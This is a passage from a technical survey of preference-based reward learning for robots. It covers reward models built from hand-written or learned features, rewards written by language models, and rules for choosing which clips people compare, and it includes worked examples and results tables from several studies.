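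People sometimes label clips wrongly, so a single answer should not permanently rule out any weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer instead makes the weights on its side of the line more probable. If one candidate pair of weights scores the chosen clip 0.5 higher than the other clip, and a second pair scores it 0.5 lower, one answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first pair by 1.65. Five such answers multiply them by 12. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and d features leave d − 1 unknowns to determine.

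Here the list of features is fixed. Suppose the person dislikes the bang when the window hits its frame, and no feature measures the impact. Two clips that differ only in the bang have the same features, so an answer about them rules out no choice of weights. If fast clips also tend to be loud, the fitted weights penalize speed, and the robot closes every window slowly, even one with a soft seal. If loudness varies independently of speed, the answers start to contradict each other and no choice of weights fits them well, which at least gives a warning.

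### Gaussian processes

A weighted sum also cannot express a preference for medium speed, because more speed must be always better or always worse. In 2020 Bıyık and colleagues removed this restriction by modelling the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which can bend in any way the labels call for. The designer still chooses what the function takes as input, and also chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the rewards of two clips correlate before any labels arrive. A common choice is

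$$k(\phi, \phi') = e^{-\|\phi - \phi'\|^2 / 2\ell^2}$$

where ℓ is a length scale. With ℓ = 1, clips whose features lie 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88, and clips 3 apart have a correlation of 0.01. An answer therefore changes the estimated reward of similar clips and hardly affects the rest, whereas in a weighted sum every answer constrains the reward everywhere. The extra flexibility costs labels, since the queries have to cover all the regions of feature space that matter, and the number of such regions can grow quickly with each added feature.

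A missing feature is still as harmful as before, and a badly chosen length scale causes further problems. If the length scale is too long, the model blurs abrupt changes, such as the difference between touching the handle and just missing it. If it is too short, the model learns little from each answer beyond how the two clips in the query compare.

### Features learned from behaviour without rewards

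*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written list with features learned from recorded behaviour that carries no rewards. Its offline method, FB-PbRL, builds on forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier published in 2021.

1. Count future visits. For a given policy, the successor measure records how often the robot will visit each state after taking a certain action now, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γ^t. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a push leaves the window half shut after one step and fully shut from the second step on. The half-shut state then counts 0.9, and the shut state counts 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1.
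2. Multiply by the reward. If the shut state earns 1 per step and every other state earns nothing, the push is worth 8.1. If somebody wants the window half shut instead, the same counts make the push worth 0.9. A new reward needs no new counting as long as the policy stays the same.
3. Compress the counts. A table of every state against every other would be far too large, so two networks stand in for it. The forward network F summarises where an action leads, the backward network B summarises a state as a destination, and pre-training adjusts them until the inner product of the two summaries gives the visit count.
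4. Describe the task by one vector, z. This is the average of B over the dataset, with each state weighted by its reward. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Pre-training draws many vectors z at random and trains a policy that takes z as an input, so every z comes with behaviour that suits it.

A new task then requires only the right z, usually a few hundred numbers. With known rewards, the fourth step gives z directly. With preference labels, Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the components of B. Pre-training also pushes these components to be uncorrelated and equally large, and in that case the weights are z itself. Write b(σ) for the average of B over a segment. The loss for a label that prefers segment 1 is

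$$L(z) = \log\left(1 + e^{-z^\top (b(\sigma^1) - b(\sigma^0))}\right)$$

This is the weighted sum of Sadigh and colleagues again, with learned features in place of chosen ones.

If B stays frozen, finding z is a convex problem. The function log(1 + e^−x) curves upwards everywhere and x is a linear function of z, so the loss for each label is convex in z, and so is the sum over all labels. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a dip that is worse than the best solution. The problem is no longer convex if B can change too, because x is then a product of two unknowns. In the simplest case, x = zb, where z and b are single numbers, the loss is 0.313 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0.693 halfway between them, at (0, 0). A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

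Convexity makes the search easy but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. With 50 labels and 200 components, z can move in at least 150 independent directions without changing the predictions for the labelled pairs. Accordingly, Yang and colleagues' error bound gets worse when the labelled pairs leave some direction of feature space uncovered. Their program also rescales z to a fixed length after every step. Vectors of a fixed length form the surface of a sphere, which is not a convex set, so the strict guarantee applies only to the search without rescaling, although Yang and colleagues consider the problem still convex.

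They tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, four for each of three walking or running robots and four for a point that moves through a maze. For each of the four environments, the networks learned from 5 million recorded steps of reward-free exploration. A scripted teacher then gave 2,000 labels per task. The table shows average scores out of 1,000, next to the best of five earlier offline methods in each group.

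| Tasks | Best earlier method | Searching for z only | Search plus fine-tuning F and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

(The 424 is the mean of the four task scores that Yang and colleagues list, although they print 345 as the average.)

Frozen features were enough to beat the earlier methods on the three robots, but they failed in the maze. Even with fine-tuning, the score for the goal in the bottom-right room was 6. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the exploration data, which rarely reached that room, and to short segments, which carry little information. Features learned from behaviour can be wrong in this way without anyone noticing, because nobody defined them by hand and a few hundred unnamed numbers are hard to inspect.

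Cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score on the four-legged robot's tasks by only about 10%. That is a good result for a neural method, though 200 was the smallest budget in this test and a program generated the labels. With human labels, the method was not clearly better than the best earlier method at pressing a button in Meta-World, succeeding in 71% of attempts against 70%. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 70 against 76 on one and 89 against 75 on the other.

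Yang and colleagues also tested fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward network first and then computing z from its output. On two walker tasks, the fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range while the true rewards spread widely, and the resulting policies scored much lower than those that used the true reward. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor would not have hurt the policies, so their low scores suggest that the fitted rewards were also wrong about which steps were good. A likely reason is that the network spread the credit for each label over the whole segment. In a separate comparison, adding a Bradley-Terry reward network to the fine-tuning stage lowered the score on the four-legged robot's tasks from 847 to 714.

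An earlier method learned its features while the robot was training, so it needed no dataset beforehand. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) split the reward model into an encoder, which turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and a linear layer, which computes a reward from that list. They used every step the robot had taken to train the encoder to predict its own encoding of the next state. Two actions with the same outcome then tend to get similar encodings, so a label about one also affects the reward predicted for the other.

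They report that 50 scripted labels did as well as 500 had done with existing methods on three simulated walking and running tasks. Their scores support this only in part. They give the average reward during training as a share of what a policy trained on the true reward collects:

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Best dynamics-aware version, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
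| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The spread between runs is about 0.2, so the first two rows are consistent with a tenfold saving, but the third is doubtful. Scores improved less on robot-arm tasks. With 2,500 labels, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for pressing a button and from 0.15 to 0.21 for sweeping a block into a hole.

One of the two versions collapsed on both arm tasks. It trains the encoder only to make the predicted next encoding match the actual one, and the two match perfectly if the encoder gives every state the same numbers. If that is what happened, the features no longer distinguished any two clips, and labels could not have helped. The other version avoids this because it must also pick the true next state out of a set of wrong ones.

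### A rough reward with a learned correction

Often somebody can write a reward that is roughly right, such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a prior reward r⁰ unchanged and use the labels only to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

The correction r′ is a neural network that also receives the value of the prior as an input and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the prior and the correction.

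Suppose the prior is the negative distance to the handle, and a person compares two 50-step clips. In the first, the gripper stays 0.02 from the handle, so the prior totals −1. In the second, the gripper pushes the window shut while 0.05 from the handle, so the prior totals −2.5. The model initially gives the second clip a 0.18 probability of being chosen. If the person chooses it, training raises the correction on steps where the window moves. A correction of 0.1 on each of the 50 steps adds 5 to the second clip's total and raises the probability to 0.97. Where no labels apply, the prior still guides the arm to the handle, which should make early clips easier to judge, as with Hejna and Sadigh's pre-trained reward.

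With a prior, the network doesn't have to learn the obvious part of the task from labels, though it has as many weights as an ordinary reward model. In tests with scripted labels, Cao and colleagues used three priors: hand-written distances, code from the language model GPT-5, and rewards learned from demonstrations. Their standard budgets for the arm tasks were 5,000 or 10,000 labels. When they cut the budget to 500 labels per run by asking for only five per session, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With the hand-written and language-model priors, the success rate stayed at 85% or above. The prior learned from demonstrations did worse with such small sessions.

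Keeping the prior fixed seems to matter. When Cao and colleagues used preference labels to fine-tune a reward learned from demonstrations, the arm pressed the button in only 20% of attempts. It succeeded in 100% of attempts when they kept the same reward fixed and learned a correction to it. They found that the fine-tuned network stopped learning because its gradient dropped almost to zero once the training loss changed from imitation to preferences.

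A wrong prior does less harm here than a wrong list of features, because the correction learned from the labels can override it. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that it rewarded moving away from the button, and the arm still reached 100% success. The reversed reward still measures distance, so the correction can learn that lower values are better. On unlocking a door, however, learning with the reversed prior was slower than with plain PEBBLE. The correction is also bounded, so it cannot reverse the order of two steps if the prior ranks them wrongly by more than 2. The program therefore scales down priors with a large spread.

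A prior can also look reasonable and still be wrong. For the two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that adds up forward speed, upright posture and height. A walker that stands still at the right height already gets half of the maximum reward, and the labels must offset this before the walker can learn to walk. A simpler prior that rewarded only an upright torso led to faster learning.

Five volunteers labelled clips to test the method on opening a window in Meta-World. The prior was just the distance from the gripper to the handle. Each run used 400 human queries, 20 at a time over the first 200,000 steps. Labelling them would take 20 to 33 minutes at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, but Cao and colleagues report the result only as curves over five runs. The screen showed the volunteers each clip's total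 ground-truth reward to help with close cases. Cao and colleagues say the volunteers did not simply follow this number, and show a comparison in which most chose the clip with the lower total. The labels are still probably more accurate than those of people who see only the video.

Their policies, trained in simulation with scripted labels, also ran on a real Franka arm. With a distance prior, the arm lifted a cube and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts after 800,000 training steps, compared with none for PEBBLE. The success rates for pushing the cube were closer, at 95% with the prior and 90% with PEBBLE.

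### Reward programs written by a language model

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the whole reward and uses people's answers to choose between versions. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes six reward programs. Reinforcement learning trains one policy on each. A person watches videos of the six trained policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the programs used to train those two policies, along with records of how each reward term behaved during training and how the best programs have changed between rounds. It uses these to write six new programs. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

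Yu and colleagues count each comparison of two videos as a query. In each round of ICPL, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. They compared ICPL with PEBBLE and two related methods on nine simulated tasks, giving those methods 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 scripted labels. All methods solved the two easiest tasks, and on the other seven ICPL scored higher than every baseline at every budget. They claim that ICPL cuts the number of queries at least 30-fold, a figure that is roughly 1,500 divided by 49.

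It is less clear how much of this saving comes from preferences. To check, Yu and colleagues had the language model write 30 programs without feedback and took the best result. The table shows the five tasks on which they also tested people. Higher scores are better, which for the quadcopter's negative scores means closer to zero.

| Task | Best baseline, up to 15,000 labels | 30 programs, no feedback | ICPL, scripted choices | ICPL, human choices |
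|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Without feedback, the language model matched or beat the baselines on all five. Most of the reduction in labels compared with PEBBLE therefore comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge and its access to the simulator's code, and the preferences add a smaller improvement. Even without feedback, somebody has to pick the best of 30 results, which would take a person 29 comparisons.

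The scoring also favours ICPL. Each score is the best of five experiments, and a single ICPL experiment trains 30 policies, so ICPL's score is the best of 150 policies, while a baseline's is the best of five. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ICPL also leads on average scores. The queries differ as well, since a video of a finished policy is more informative than a clip of a second or two and probably takes longer to watch.

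In the human trials, five volunteers with no experience of the tasks made the choices. Their choices improved scores by an average of 18% over the programs without feedback, compared with 27% for scripted choices. More than half of the 18% comes from the quadcopter, where the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. On the humanoid and the Allegro hand, human choices improved the score by about 1%. Yu and colleagues left out one task, in which a four-legged robot follows random commands, because people could not tell from the videos whether it obeyed.

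The method looks more useful for a task that has no score. When the language model was asked to make a humanoid jump like a person, its first programs made the humanoid lift one leg and push off with the other. After volunteers gave feedback, later programs made it bend and use both legs. Most viewers in a separate group preferred this jump to the one from programs written without feedback.

A person using ICPL can only choose among behaviours that the programs produce. If all six policies share a fault, choosing the best and worst won't reveal it. Every round also requires six complete training runs. In simulation, Yu and colleagues finished an experiment in under a day on one machine, but few laboratories could train 30 policies from scratch on a real robot.

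### Choosing among a vision-language model's scores

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses human choices to select scores instead of programs, which avoids training a policy for every candidate. The goal was to improve a real Unitree G1 humanoid at packing a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier and passing a plate from one hand to the other. One expert watched 100 pairs of recorded attempts and chose the better of each pair. GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, then scored frames from each attempt between 0 and 100, repeating this 12 times with some randomness to produce 12 candidate reward sequences per attempt. A program selected one sequence for each attempt so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. A smaller model, trained to reproduce the selected scores, served as the reward model for all three tasks.

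The 100 labels do little to narrow down the candidates. Two attempts with 12 sequences each allow 144 combinations, and one label rules out only those whose totals rank the attempts in the wrong order. The 100 pairs covered about 200 attempts, so most attempts appeared in only one pair. The program could usually match a label by choosing a sequence with a high total for the winner and one with a low total for the loser, but many other combinations would have matched it equally well.

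The instructions to the vision-language model therefore determine most of the reward. For each task, the user writes a list of milestones with a score for each, and a list of failures that set the score to zero. If neither list mentions squeezing the bottle too hard, the 12 candidates are unlikely to differ in how they treat it, and the expert's answers cannot add that criterion. The instructions also have the model judge each frame separately, in shuffled order. The expert considered how smooth the motion was, which is hard to judge from a single frame.

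The robot did improve. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned its policy, a large pre-trained model called Gemini Robotics On-Device, on two hours of human demonstrations per task. They then ran two cycles in which the robot attempted each task 100 times, the reward model scored the attempts, and the policy trained on the scored attempts.

| Task | Success after demonstrations | Success after two cycles |
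|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | 93% | 100% |
| Inserting a bottle | 70% | 98% |
| Passing a plate | 53% | 96% |

These are among the strongest results on a real robot from so few human comparisons, but the comparisons may have contributed little to them. Chen and colleagues do not report a run in which the reward model learned from unselected scores, so the milestones might have produced the same gains without any preference labels.

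## Choosing which behaviours to compare

A program can cut twenty minutes of recorded arm movement into 1,200 one-second clips, which form about 719,000 pairs. A person will judge perhaps a hundred of them, so the program needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show. Several rules should in theory work much better than choosing at random, but in practice they often choose pairs that people can't judge, and the evidence that they save labels is mixed.

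### Four selection rules

Uniform sampling gives every pair of behaviours the same chance of being chosen. It works before there are any labels, but the reward model could already predict the answers to many of its queries.

The other three rules score a pair using the predictions of several candidate rewards. P_w is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a person whose reward is w prefers segment 1. E_w is the average over the candidates, weighted by each one's probability given the labels so far.

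Volume removal is the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used with their weighted sums of features. An answer in favour of segment 1 multiplies each candidate's probability by P_w, so it removes a share 1 − P_w of that candidate. An answer in favour of segment 0 removes a share P_w. The program picks the pair for which even the less useful answer removes as much as possible:

$$\max_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1)}\ \min\left(E_w[1-P_w],\ E_w[P_w]\right)$$

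The two shares add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. If the person never makes a mistake, every P_w is 0 or 1, and a score of 0.5 means the answer will eliminate half of the candidates. The rule is flawed when answers are noisy, because two identical clips also score 0.5. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer reduces every candidate's weight equally and doesn't help distinguish between them.

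Expected information gain avoids this flaw by measuring how much the answer should reveal about w, in bits:

$$I = H(E_w[P_w]) - E_w[H(P_w)], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would be if the right reward were known. For identical clips both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this rule with an extra assumption about attention. For each query, the robot sets how strongly each feature influences the person's answer, and a feature set to zero has no effect on the prediction.

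Both rules need a probability for every candidate reward, which is hard to maintain for a neural network with tens of thousands of weights. The usual substitute is an ensemble. The program trains K reward models, typically three, on the same labels but from different random starting weights, and picks the pairs on which their predictions P_k spread the most around their mean P̄:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(P_k - \bar P)^2}$$

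Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair. The mean is 0.5, the deviations are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the standard deviation is 0.33. For a second pair they give 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the program selects the first pair for a person to label. The table adds two more pairs and lists the scores of all four under each rule, assuming the three models are equally probable.

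| Predictions of the three models | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (identical clips) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal rejects only the last pair, whose answer is predictable. The other two rules rank the four pairs in the same order, but disagreement takes much less computation for a neural network. Hejna and Sadigh choose the first session's queries at random. After that, they draw ten random pairs for every query they need and keep the pairs with the highest disagreement.

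An ensemble can miss a mistake that all its members share. If all three models have learned to reward being near the handle, they all give a high score to a clip of an arm idling there. Because the scores agree, the program doesn't select that clip to show to a person, although the person's answer would correct all three models.

### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

Hejna and Sadigh say the disagreement rule produced the queries that their users could not judge, because the behaviours it chooses "often look identical to humans". A reward model receives joint positions as exact numbers, so three models can disagree strongly about a difference of a few degrees that nobody would notice on video.

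This lowers the value of a query much more than the selection rules account for. Suppose a person can see the difference in the 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 pair only one time in four and otherwise guesses. The predictions for the person's actual answer shrink to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the information gain falls from 0.35 bits to 0.02. A pair with predictions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 whose difference is always visible gives 0.08 bits, about four times as much. The disagreement rule would still choose the first pair, because its score is 0.33 and the second pair's is 0.16.

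A skip button recovers some of the lost information. If the person skips instead of guessing, one query in four still gives the full 0.35 bits, an average of 0.09 bits per query. That is more than four times the average with guessing, because guesses are no longer mixed in with real judgements. However, people must recognise when they can't see a difference, and a skipped query still takes some of their time.

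Besides adding the skip button, Hejna and Sadigh relied less on disagreement when people gave the labels. In their human tests on Meta-World, they doubled policy training between sessions from 5,000 steps to 10,000 and chose the first half of all queries at random. Because the labels came from two selection rules, the good results don't show that disagreement selection works with people.

*DAPPER* (2025) measured how often people can answer preference queries. The experimenters chose a target behaviour and counted the clip closer to it in each pair as the correct answer. When the two behaviours were very similar, participants called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose a clip, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the measured difference exceeded 0.3. At the worst of these rates, 100 queries about very similar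 behaviours would give 60 ties, 32 correct labels and eight wrong ones.

*CLARIFY* (2025) learns a representation that puts good and bad segments in separate clusters, and uses it to select pairs that are clearly different. In its human test, labellers gave 20 preference labels per run and skipped unclear queries. They could answer a larger share of CLARIFY's queries than of the comparison methods' queries, and their answers to CLARIFY's queries agreed with the ground-truth reward more often.

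### SENIOR: clips with visible motion

In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) select pairs by how the gripper moves, because they reason that a person can't say much about an arm that hardly moves, or about two arms making the same movement. The selection takes three steps.

1. Draw random pairs of segments from the stored behaviour.
2. Give each pair a motion score and keep the highest-scoring 30%. For each segment, the program estimates a density f̂ over gripper positions, which is high wherever the gripper lingers. The score for a pair is

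$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p \in \sigma^0} \hat f_{0}(p) + \sum_{p \in \sigma^1} \hat f_{1}(p)}$$

3. Find the main axis of movement in each segment by principal component analysis, which gives the direction in which positions vary the most. Ask about the pairs whose axes have the lowest cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In a 50-step segment, the density sum for a motionless gripper is up to 50 times the sum for one that never returns near the same place. If we scale these sums to 50 and 1, a pair of moving clips scores 1/2, a pair of motionless clips 1/100, and a mixed pair 1/51, so a single motionless clip is enough to give a pair a low score. Scoring pairs this way makes the queries easier to answer, but it also removes most clips of an arm idling beside the handle, and those clips would correct a reward for merely being near it.

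The direction score also has a weakness, because principal component analysis finds a line whose positive direction is arbitrary. Without a further rule to set that direction, the score can't reliably tell an arm pushing the window shut from one pulling it open, which is the contrast a person would find easiest to judge.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher, using 250 labels for four of them and 1,000 for the other two. The table shows success rates after a million steps, averaged over five runs.

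| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 250 | 82% | 92% |
| Close a window | 250 | 60% | 98% |
| Press a handle | 250 | 42% | 94% |
| Open a window | 250 | 20% | 68% |
| Open a door | 1,000 | 60% | 80% |
| Unlock a door | 1,000 | 52% | 84% |

The average rises from 53% to 86%. With Meta-Reward-Net as the base method instead, it rises from 54% to 97%. That version locked the door almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Ni and colleagues claim that it needs at most a quarter as many labels.

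Some of this gain comes from SENIOR's exploration bonus rather than its choice of queries. When Ni and colleagues removed either the bonus or the query selection, the method still did better than plain Meta-Reward-Net. Query selection mattered most for locking the door, and exploration for pressing the handle.

These tests also cannot show whether the pairs are easier for people to compare. A scripted teacher gains nothing from clearer pairs, so the improvement probably means that clips with more movement give more information about the task. Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulation, again without human labels, and tested the policy from each method's best run on a real UR5 arm. SENIOR's policy opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts and a box in 90%, while no other method exceeded 55% on either task.

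### STAIR: clips from the same stage

*STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem Torne and colleagues raise about comparing clips from different stages of a task. It calls this problem stage misalignment and tries to select pairs from the same stage.

A counting argument supports comparing actions only within the same stage of a task. Suppose a task has three stages with four possible actions in each. Ranking all 12 combinations of stage and action takes at least 29 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 12! possible orders and each answer at best halves the number of orders that remain. Ranking the four actions separately within each stage takes five comparisons per stage, or 15 in total.

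The argument depends on a simplifying assumption in Luan and colleagues' model that every action leads to the next stage. A real arm can stay beside the handle forever, and comparisons made only within stages would not show that pulling the handle is better than waiting next to it. Some comparisons across stages are therefore still useful.

Such comparisons may also be less confusing than Luan and colleagues suggest. They labelled 20 pairs of expert clips per task themselves and clearly tended to prefer the clip from later in the task. This fairly predictable pattern suggests that the main problem with these queries is that they provide little information about what to do within a stage.

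STAIR has to recognise stages without anyone defining them. It uses the successor distance, which is small if the current policy easily gets from one state to another:

$$d(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here p(y | x) is the probability of reaching state y from state x, with later visits counting for less. Suppose y is the gripper touching the handle and p(y | y) is 0.2. If x is a position just in front of the handle with p(y | x) = 0.1, the distance is log 2 = 0.69. If x is far away with p(y | x) = 0.002, the distance is log 100 = 4.6. A neural network learns these distances from recent attempts by learning to predict whether two states come from the same attempt.

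For each candidate pair of segments, the program averages four distances: start to start, end to end, and each segment's start to the other's end. It rescales the result to between 0 and 1 and calls it d_stage. It also computes the variance of the ensemble's predictions, rescaled in the same way, as d_state. It then asks about the pairs with the highest score:

$$I = (2 - d_{\text{stage}})(0.1 + d_{\text{state}})$$

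A pair from nearly the same stage (d_stage = 0.1) with moderate disagreement (d_state = 0.5) scores 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. A pair from very different stages (0.9) with high disagreement (0.9) scores slightly lower, at 1.1 × 1.0 = 1.10. The first factor ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0.1 to 1.1, so disagreement can change the score by a larger ratio. STAIR therefore still selects pairs mainly by disagreement, with a preference for pairs from the same stage, and it will select some pairs from different stages.

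Luan and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 20,000 scripted labels per task. For opening a door in Meta-World, they also varied the budget:

| Labels | PEBBLE | STAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 100% |

In this test, PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement but otherwise used much the same settings, so the stage term probably explains most of the difference. The gain is larger with fewer labels. However, 500 labels is far more than a person would normally give, and the robot opened the door only about half the time, with a spread of 23 percentage points between runs.

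The evaluation included a small human check. The authors looked at 50 queries per task, shuffled so that they didn't know which method had chosen each one, and judged whether the two clips came from the same stage. They judged that this was true of more of STAIR's queries than PEBBLE's. This supports the distance measure, but nobody trained a policy on human answers to these queries.

### Asking about what the robot does now

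An online program stores everything the robot has done, including its first aimless movements. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling both often select clips of old behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Labelling such a clip may improve the reward model overall but do little to improve the robot's behaviour.

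In the simplest example, a point has to cross a square to a goal in the opposite corner, with eight queries about five-step segments. Uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling kept choosing segments away from the point's current route. Choosing segments at random from the point's most recent attempts led to faster learning.

They also give a bound on the error in the robot's estimate of how good its actions are. Let ε be the average error of the reward model over the states and actions that the current policy visits, γ the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and α the error from estimating values imperfectly. The average error in the estimated values is then at most

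$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated value. The bound doesn't include reward errors in places the policy never visits, but it only covers judging the current policy. To improve, the robot also has to know whether actions it doesn't yet take would be better, so some queries about unfamiliar behaviour could be worthwhile. Hu and colleagues tested this and found that performance on simulated walking and running fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store.

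QPA, a method from Hu and colleagues, picks pairs to compare at random from the last 10 to 60 attempts. A simulated two-legged walker trained with QPA on 100 scripted labels scored 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE with disagreement selection and 949 for training on the true reward. QPA also changes how the policy reuses experience and how the reward model uses each label, so query selection doesn't explain the whole difference. When Hu and colleagues added only their selection rule to PEBBLE, its performance still improved considerably on all three tasks they tried.

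The benefit is less certain for robot arms. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, QPA averaged 53% over the six Meta-World tasks, the same as PEBBLE. QPA did better at pressing the handle (80% against 42%) and worse at closing the window (26% against 60%). Ni and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Once the policy settles down, its recent attempts also look more and more alike, so people would probably find pairs drawn from them harder to judge.

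### Several queries at once

The selection rules score one query at a time, as if the program could refit the reward model after each answer. Refitting that often would make people wait, so programs usually present queries in batches. Hejna and Sadigh used eight or ten queries per session in their human tests on Meta-World, and Luan and colleagues used 50 per session in theirs.

The highest-scoring pairs in a batch are likely to resemble each other, because whatever makes the models disagree about one pair makes them disagree about similar ones. If the models' predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the first answer gives 0.35 bits of information on average, and a second answer about an equivalent pair adds only 0.22. The second figure assumes that the person's mistakes on the two pairs are independent. If the person simply answers both the same way, the second answer adds almost nothing.

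One remedy is to shortlist more high-scoring pairs than needed, sort them into as many clusters as there are queries, and ask about the pair at the centre of each cluster. Hu and colleagues list this among several ways to select a batch, but say that such methods add computation and often improve the policy little. Smaller sessions also help. A budget of 64 labels allows eight sessions of eight, with a refit after each, whereas a single session of 50 would use most of the labels before the program had learned anything from the answers.

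### Does active selection save labels?

In the most direct test on robot arms, Hejna and Sadigh compared disagreement selection with uniform sampling in an ablation of their pre-trained method on Meta-World. Disagreement selection improved performance on some tasks, most clearly on opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. All the labels came from a scripted teacher.

Other accounts of the robot literature also disagree about whether choosing queries carefully helps. Hu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which carefully chosen queries often did only marginally better than random ones. Ni and colleagues, citing the PEBBLE paper, say that informative queries help on complex tasks.

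Both could be right if the benefit depends on how rare the useful clips are. If one clip in 50 shows the drawer moving, only about 4% of random pairs contain such a clip, so 64 random queries would include two or three of these pairs. A rule that finds them could save many labels. If half of the clips show the drawer moving, 75% of random pairs contain one, and the rule would save few labels. This might also explain why random sampling does well in QPA, which has already narrowed the choice to recent behaviour.

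Recent comparisons on language models give some further evidence, though their data are text rather than robot movements. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a two-stage active rule with random selection, using equal numbers of labels, and found random selection hard to beat. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human judgments about chatbot replies, adding 50 labels at a time. Selecting the pairs with the most uncertain answers tended to lag at first and did well only later. A rule that spreads queries widely over the possible features did well early and then stalled. If the same holds for robots, uncertainty-based selection is least useful with the small numbers of labels that people can manage.

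Experiments with a scripted teacher also don't account for queries that a person can't answer. Suppose a person skips half of the queries chosen by disagreement but only a tenth of those chosen at random. Out of 64 queries, the person would then label 32 chosen by disagreement or about 58 chosen at random. Each label from the disagreement method would have to improve the reward model as much as 1.8 random labels for the two methods to do equally well.

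## Asking for more than a single choice

A person who has watched two clips usually knows more about them than which one is better. They may have noticed that the robot moved faster in one, or dropped the cup in the other. A more detailed question can collect some of this information, but it takes longer to answer, and a wrong answer can distort the learned reward more.

Showing more clips is one way to get more than one bit per query. Picking the best of five has five possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. Ranking three clips has six possible answers, so it carries up to 2.6 bits, although the person watches only three clips. Palan and colleagues compared the two methods on a driving task and a lunar-lander game with 25 queries each, and ranking three options did as well as picking the best of five.

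The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of effort when the questions differ. For example, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that a person who gives 100 comparisons has to assess twice as many attempts as one who gives 100 ratings.

### Ranked lists

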